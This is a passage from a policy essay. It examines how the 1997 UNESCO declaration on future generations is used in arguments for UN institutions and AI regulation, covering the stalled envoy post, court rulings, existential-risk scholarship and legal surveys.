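In 1996 the experts at Taormina proposed a supervising body, but the clause was dropped before the declaration was adopted. The 2024 text kept the envoy, but the post has had no funding. Tilbury reports that weeks after the summit a senior UN official, Guy Ryder, told a conference that the appointment would come "in the coming weeks". In March 2025, according to Global Issues, Guterres was still promising it for later that year. In June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post, and the proposed 2026 budget did not include it.

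UN staff had finished the terms of reference by July 2025. The United Nations now says the appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of its finances and its UN80 reform programme. A search of news reports up to early December 2026 found no appointment. Guterres leaves office at the end of that month, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

Jamaica and the Netherlands have brought together a Group of Friends of Future Generations, a coalition of states that presses for implementation. The Secretary-General's office is also setting up a network of officials across the UN to act as contact points on the subject. The United Nations' *Paragraph 31*, another tracking page, lists the network as "in progress", with a deadline of 30 June 2026. Member states discussed how to fit the Pact and the UN80 reforms together on 24 April 2026, according to IISD's *Member States Explore Alignment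 Between UN80, Pact for the Future* (2026). They took stock of the Pact again in July.

Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, thinks this routine work may prove as important as an envoy. She contrasts the UN's slow progress with that of the European Commission, which adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026 and presented it as the EU's contribution to the Pact. The strategy has a named commissioner and a progress report due in early 2028, timed to match the UN review. The Commission has also promised an index of fairness between generations. The strategy mainly covers housing, jobs, education and inherited wealth, so the people it would help most directly are already alive.

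### The courts

In his 2023 brief, Guterres wrote that courts were increasingly reinforcing the protection of future generations, especially in cases about the environment and nuclear testing. He did not connect any of these cases with the 1997 declaration, and judges were using the idea before the declaration was adopted. Ban's 2013 report for the United Nations mentions a well-known Philippine case, decided by the country's Supreme Court in 1993, that accepted the protection of natural resources in the name of future generations.

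The International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change grew out of a campaign that Vanuatu started in 2022. The United Nations brief records that the campaign referred specifically to obligations towards future generations. The campaign did not need UNESCO's text to do this, because the 1992 climate convention, a treaty that binds nearly every state, already includes the principle that its parties should protect the climate system for present and future generations. A lawyer would normally cite the treaty first and a UNESCO declaration, if at all, as supporting material. A passage about future generations in a judgment is therefore weak evidence that the declaration influenced the judges unless they cite it by name.

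## How scholars of existential risk use the declaration, and whether the argument holds

Two months before Guterres published his policy brief on future generations, four scholars published *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* through the University of Oxford (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023). Their brief advised governments on what to put in the declaration that the UN adopted in 2024. One of the four, Toby Ord, is a philosopher known for *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about existential risk.

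They wanted the new declaration to cover existential risk alongside sustainability, emerging technology and long-term development. They reported that researchers thought the most worrying risks might come from new technologies, particularly powerful AI systems that are not aligned with human values.

One sentence in their chapter on existing law quotes the 1997 declaration's preamble, which states that humankind's existence is threatened, along with the opening of Article 3 and the second sentence of Article 6. The chapter is meant to show that a new declaration would not be "fabricating an issue without firm precedent and popular support".

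As a foundation for existential risk in particular, however, Hale and colleagues cite the Sendai Framework, a 2015 UN agreement under which each state has the primary responsibility to prevent and reduce disaster risk. This is surprising, since Article 3 of the UNESCO declaration is about the survival of humankind and the Sendai Framework is about disasters in general. The declaration is one item in their long list of precedents, and their proposals don't depend on it.

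### What the quotation leaves out

Hale and colleagues end their quotation of Article 3 before the words "with due respect for the dignity of the human person" and omit the next sentence, which protects "the nature and form of human life". Their quotation is accurate, and the omitted words do not remove the duty to keep humankind in existence.

The missing words affect how well Article 3 fits the idea of existential risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the standard definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which concerns the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the destruction of its potential. Under that definition, it need not be a catastrophe if people gradually turn themselves into a very different species, but Article 3's second sentence seems to forbid this. UNESCO's member states endorsed the survival of human beings in something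 like their present form, which is not quite what Bostrom wants to protect.

The Oxford scholars also quote a sentence from Article 6 without the article's heading, and that heading may limit the sentence to biology. They leave out Article 4, which suits AI better. Two months later, Guterres chose Article 4 over Article 6.

### The Legal Priorities Project's evidence

Hale and colleagues also rely on two studies from the Legal Priorities Project (now the Institute for Law and AI), which does legal research aimed at reducing existential risk. According to EA Forum's *Legal Priorities Project*, the idea came from an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in 2018, and the project started in 2020. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) *Legal Priorities Research*, the project's 2021 research agenda by Winter, Schuett and colleagues, lists artificial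 intelligence, synthetic biology and institutional design as focus areas, along with research on how to set priorities.

In one of the two studies, *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2021), Araujo and Koessler found that 81 of 196 national constitutions (41%) referred to future generations. A constitution binds the state that adopts it, so this is better evidence of acceptance than a UNESCO declaration. But in a shorter article of the same title, published on Verfassungsblog in 2022, they add that many constitutions mention future generations only in the preamble, and that practical effects often lag behind the text.

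The subject matter is also a poor match for extinction. Of the constitutions that mention future generations, 62% do so in connection with the environment, 35% with natural resources, and 22% without any other theme. Most of these states have accepted that their descendants should inherit forests and clean water, but they may never have considered the possibility of human extinction.

In the other study, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, the project's founder, surveyed more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. The academics rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's law protects the welfare of various groups, and how much it should. The groups included people living now, people living more than a century from now, animals and the environment. Martínez and Winter also surveyed more than 1,000 adults in the United States.

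*Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) summarises the survey results. Respondents wanted the law to protect people in the far future roughly two and a half to three times as much as they thought it did, but this was only about as much protection as they thought living people already had. Among the academics, 74.5% agreed that the law offers feasible and predictable ways to influence the world at least 100 years ahead, and 40.9% agreed for at least 1,000 years. They had less confidence in the law's ability to help with AI (56%) than with climate change (84%).

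Martínez and Winter call the result "a democratic mandate", which is too strong. Respondents did not have to say what they would give up for people in 2150. Winter himself pointed out another oddity in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021). The academics rated environmental law as a better way to protect the future than law as a whole, which includes environmental law. This suggests that they were expressing sympathy for the aim more than a considered view of what law can do.

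Neither of the two Verfassungsblog articles mentions the 1997 declaration. The researchers base their case on national constitutions and on opinion, not on what UNESCO's member states agreed.

### Have states accepted a duty?

Hale and colleagues make their points in separate chapters, but together the points form an argument for new institutions:

1. States have already accepted a responsibility to keep humankind in existence.
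2. Advanced AI might end humankind or permanently ruin its prospects.
3. Governments acting separately will do too little about such a risk.
4. The UN therefore needs an office and a forum for future generations.

The obvious objection to the opening claim is that the 1997 text is not binding. Hale and colleagues acknowledge that the declaration they were proposing "would not itself create new substantive legal obligations", but they think such a text can still be a reference point for later treaties, laws and judgments. The 1997 declaration can also serve as a reference point. It shows diplomats who think human extinction is too strange a subject for the UN that UNESCO's member states have already addressed it in writing.

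It is harder to answer the suspicion that states agreed to the declaration because it did not require them to spend money, report to anyone or stop any activity. Even binding promises to future generations can go unfulfilled. Hale and colleagues list the constitutions of Niger and South Sudan as examples of existing protection, because both establish funds for future generations. But more than a year earlier, Winter had told Hear This Idea that such funds were never set up in South Sudan and Nigeria, probably meaning Niger. If governments can fail to set up funds written into their constitutions, a promise to "strive" in a UNESCO declaration is weak evidence of what they would do.

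Hale and colleagues compare their proposal with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was also non-binding when it was adopted in 1948 but later became the basis for dozens of treaties and several courts. The comparison shows that a declaration can lead to binding law, but not that it will. The two main human rights treaties followed the Universal Declaration within 18 years, while the 1997 declaration has led to nothing similar in 29 years.

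Another danger is that advocates read more into such texts than they contain. Hale and colleagues write that future generations have no voice to defend "their own right to life", although UNESCO's member states had deliberately avoided giving them rights. They also read a 2021 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court as suggesting that rights to life and health extend to future generations. Araujo and Koessler, whose research they cite, are more careful. The court struck down parts of a climate law because delay would restrict the freedom of people alive today. As of 2022, Verfassungsblog recorded no case anywhere of a court enforcing an explicit right of future generations.

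The Maastricht Principles create a similar difficulty because, as Basson and Liebenberg (2025) explain, they both affirm obligations that already bind states and offer a "progressive interpretation" of the law. Anyone who cites a principle as settled law needs to check whether it states an existing obligation.

### Does the duty extend to AI?

Even if states accepted a duty to keep humankind in existence, whether it required them to act on AI would depend on how likely the danger is and how much they would have to give up to prevent it. The 1997 declaration has no rule about either. Hale and colleagues want governments to consider even improbable risks, just as people wear seat belts on drives that will almost certainly end safely. Wearing a seat belt is almost no burden, so the comparison supports small precautions, such as testing a model before release, better than it supports burdensome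 ones, such as halting development for years.

John McGinnis, a lawyer and critic of regulation whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about the existential risk. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI could lend him some support, since it encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life. A government could therefore cite the 1997 declaration to justify slowing AI down, or the 2021 recommendation to justify deploying it faster.

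Druzin and colleagues, law professors in Hong Kong, try to derive a duty to regulate AI from law that already binds states. They start from the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage that are scientifically uncertain. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that it has spread from the environment to public health. Because many AI experts fear irreversible harm to humanity, Druzin and colleagues conclude that the principle covers AI too.

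Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life in the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors that treaty, holds that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, and that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. In a case about rising seas, it considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. The duty also covers threats from private companies and those that start in one country and kill people in another. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

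The argument from the right to life has three advantages over one based on the 1997 declaration. It places the duty on states, whereas the declaration mostly addresses "the present generations". Human rights courts and committees already exist to hear complaints. And the argument does not depend on the interests of people who may never be born, because the right to life protects the living.

The precautionary principle is far from settled law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a World Trade Organization panel's 2006 finding that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. Some lawyers think it applies only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach for environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development, but not for technology in general. Lawyers also disagree about whether the principle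 requires governments to act or only permits them to. If it only permits action, it would help a state defend its AI rules against a trade complaint, but it would not oblige other states to adopt any.

Even so, a lawyer who wanted to show that states must regulate AI would do better to start here than with Article 3. But Druzin and colleagues argue that states should regulate AI and cooperate with each other, which governments could do without creating an office for future generations.

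### Does the duty call for a new institution?

Hale and colleagues' main argument for institutions comes from economics. Protection against extinction benefits every country, so a state that pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit and tends to spend too little. Future people, who would benefit most, have no vote. This is a good reason for international cooperation, but it doesn't depend on the UNESCO declaration.

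Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals, and argue that we should give significant weight to institutions' very long-term effects. This would help in choosing between possible institutions, but it does not show that a UN office is the right one.

The 1997 declaration is an awkward precedent for new institutions. If its adoption is evidence that states accept a duty to future people, then the dropping of the clause that proposed a supervising body is evidence that they were unwilling to have that duty supervised. This evidence is weak, because nobody has established why the clause was dropped, but it counts against the case for a new institution, and Hale and colleagues do not mention it.

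Winter gave another reason for doubt in his 2021 interview. From the constitutional research, he thought that provisions that grew out of environmental rights, as in Germany and Brazil, had protected future people better in practice than dedicated bodies such as funds and commissioners. His "best guess" was to connect the rights of future people with those of people alive today, and he was interested in courts because they protect groups that lose elections. He stressed that this was a guess, but he founded the project whose studies Hale and colleagues cite, and his view counts against making a special office the top priority.

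### Who may speak for the unborn?

Future generations could not choose or dismiss the person who ran an office representing them. Donati, Rosoux and Ruiz Fabri point out that most legal systems have a concept of the absent, meaning someone who has left home temporarily or for good. Unlike future people, an absent person is a known individual, usually with a family who know what he or she would have wanted. Hale and colleagues compare future people with young children, who also cannot speak for themselves. Children can complain about a bad guardian once they grow up, but people born in 2200 will be too late to correct an official who misrepresented them in 2027.

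Hale and colleagues offer a partial answer by concentrating on threats to future people's existence and freedom to choose, rather than trying to predict what they will want. Almost any future person would presumably prefer not to live in the ruins of a civilisation. The answer works less well when a decision involves a trade-off. If a two-year delay in AI development reduced the risk of extinction but also postponed a cure for cancer, a commissioner who supported the delay on behalf of future people would be giving a personal opinion, because those people do not yet have one.

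How much this matters depends on the office's powers. Hale and colleagues wanted an official who would publish reports on future risks, review important UN decisions and point out where they neglected future people. Governments could ignore a mistaken report, but a representative with votes would be harder to justify. *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a chapter by Tyler John and William MacAskill, proposes legislative houses for future generations, research institutions, "futures assemblies" and "posterity impact assessments". The assessments resemble Article 5(4) of the 1997 declaration and raise the fewest problems of representation, because elected politicians would still make the decision.

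Some people also object that concern for the unborn diverts attention from people who are poor or in danger now. Hale and colleagues reply that prevention helps both groups. They estimate that the United States spent less than $10 billion a year on preventing pandemics before COVID-19, while projections put the disease's lasting economic cost above $50 trillion worldwide. They add that most people born in the rest of this century will live in the Global South. The pandemic figures are persuasive, but they show that prevention is worthwhile for people already alive. The objection has more force where the interests of present and future people conflict, for example if a government cut its aid budget to pay for a bunker that might keep a few thousand people alive after a catastrophe.

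### What happened to the proposals

Hale and colleagues thought a High Commissioner for Future Generations would be more independent and more effective than a special envoy. The UN has only two high commissioners, for human rights and for refugees. Governments took note of the envoy option rather than creating a third high commissioner, and the envoy post was still unfilled in early December 2026.

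The most ambitious idea for the forum was to revive the Trusteeship Council, a principal organ of the UN that oversaw decolonisation and stopped work in 1994. The alternatives included a new council like the Human Rights Council, a body under the General Assembly, and an informal group of interested states. The Group of Friends that Jamaica and the Netherlands have brought together resembles the last of these. Hale and colleagues suggested that a forum might begin as a network and become more formal later, so the group could be a start. However, governments have agreed to only one General Assembly meeting on the 2024 declaration.

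The existential-risk scholars had warned that a declaration should not assume that future generations will have the chance to live, but the definition in the 2024 text does assume this. They had also asked for a review of the principles about every 25 years, with no end date.

Other supporters of future generations no longer rely on declarations for protection. JESC (2025), a Jesuit social centre in Brussels, welcomed the 2024 declaration as a sign of political will but objected that it has no legal force. It also welcomed the EU's commissioner for intergenerational fairness, and now wants the EU to legislate to protect future generations.
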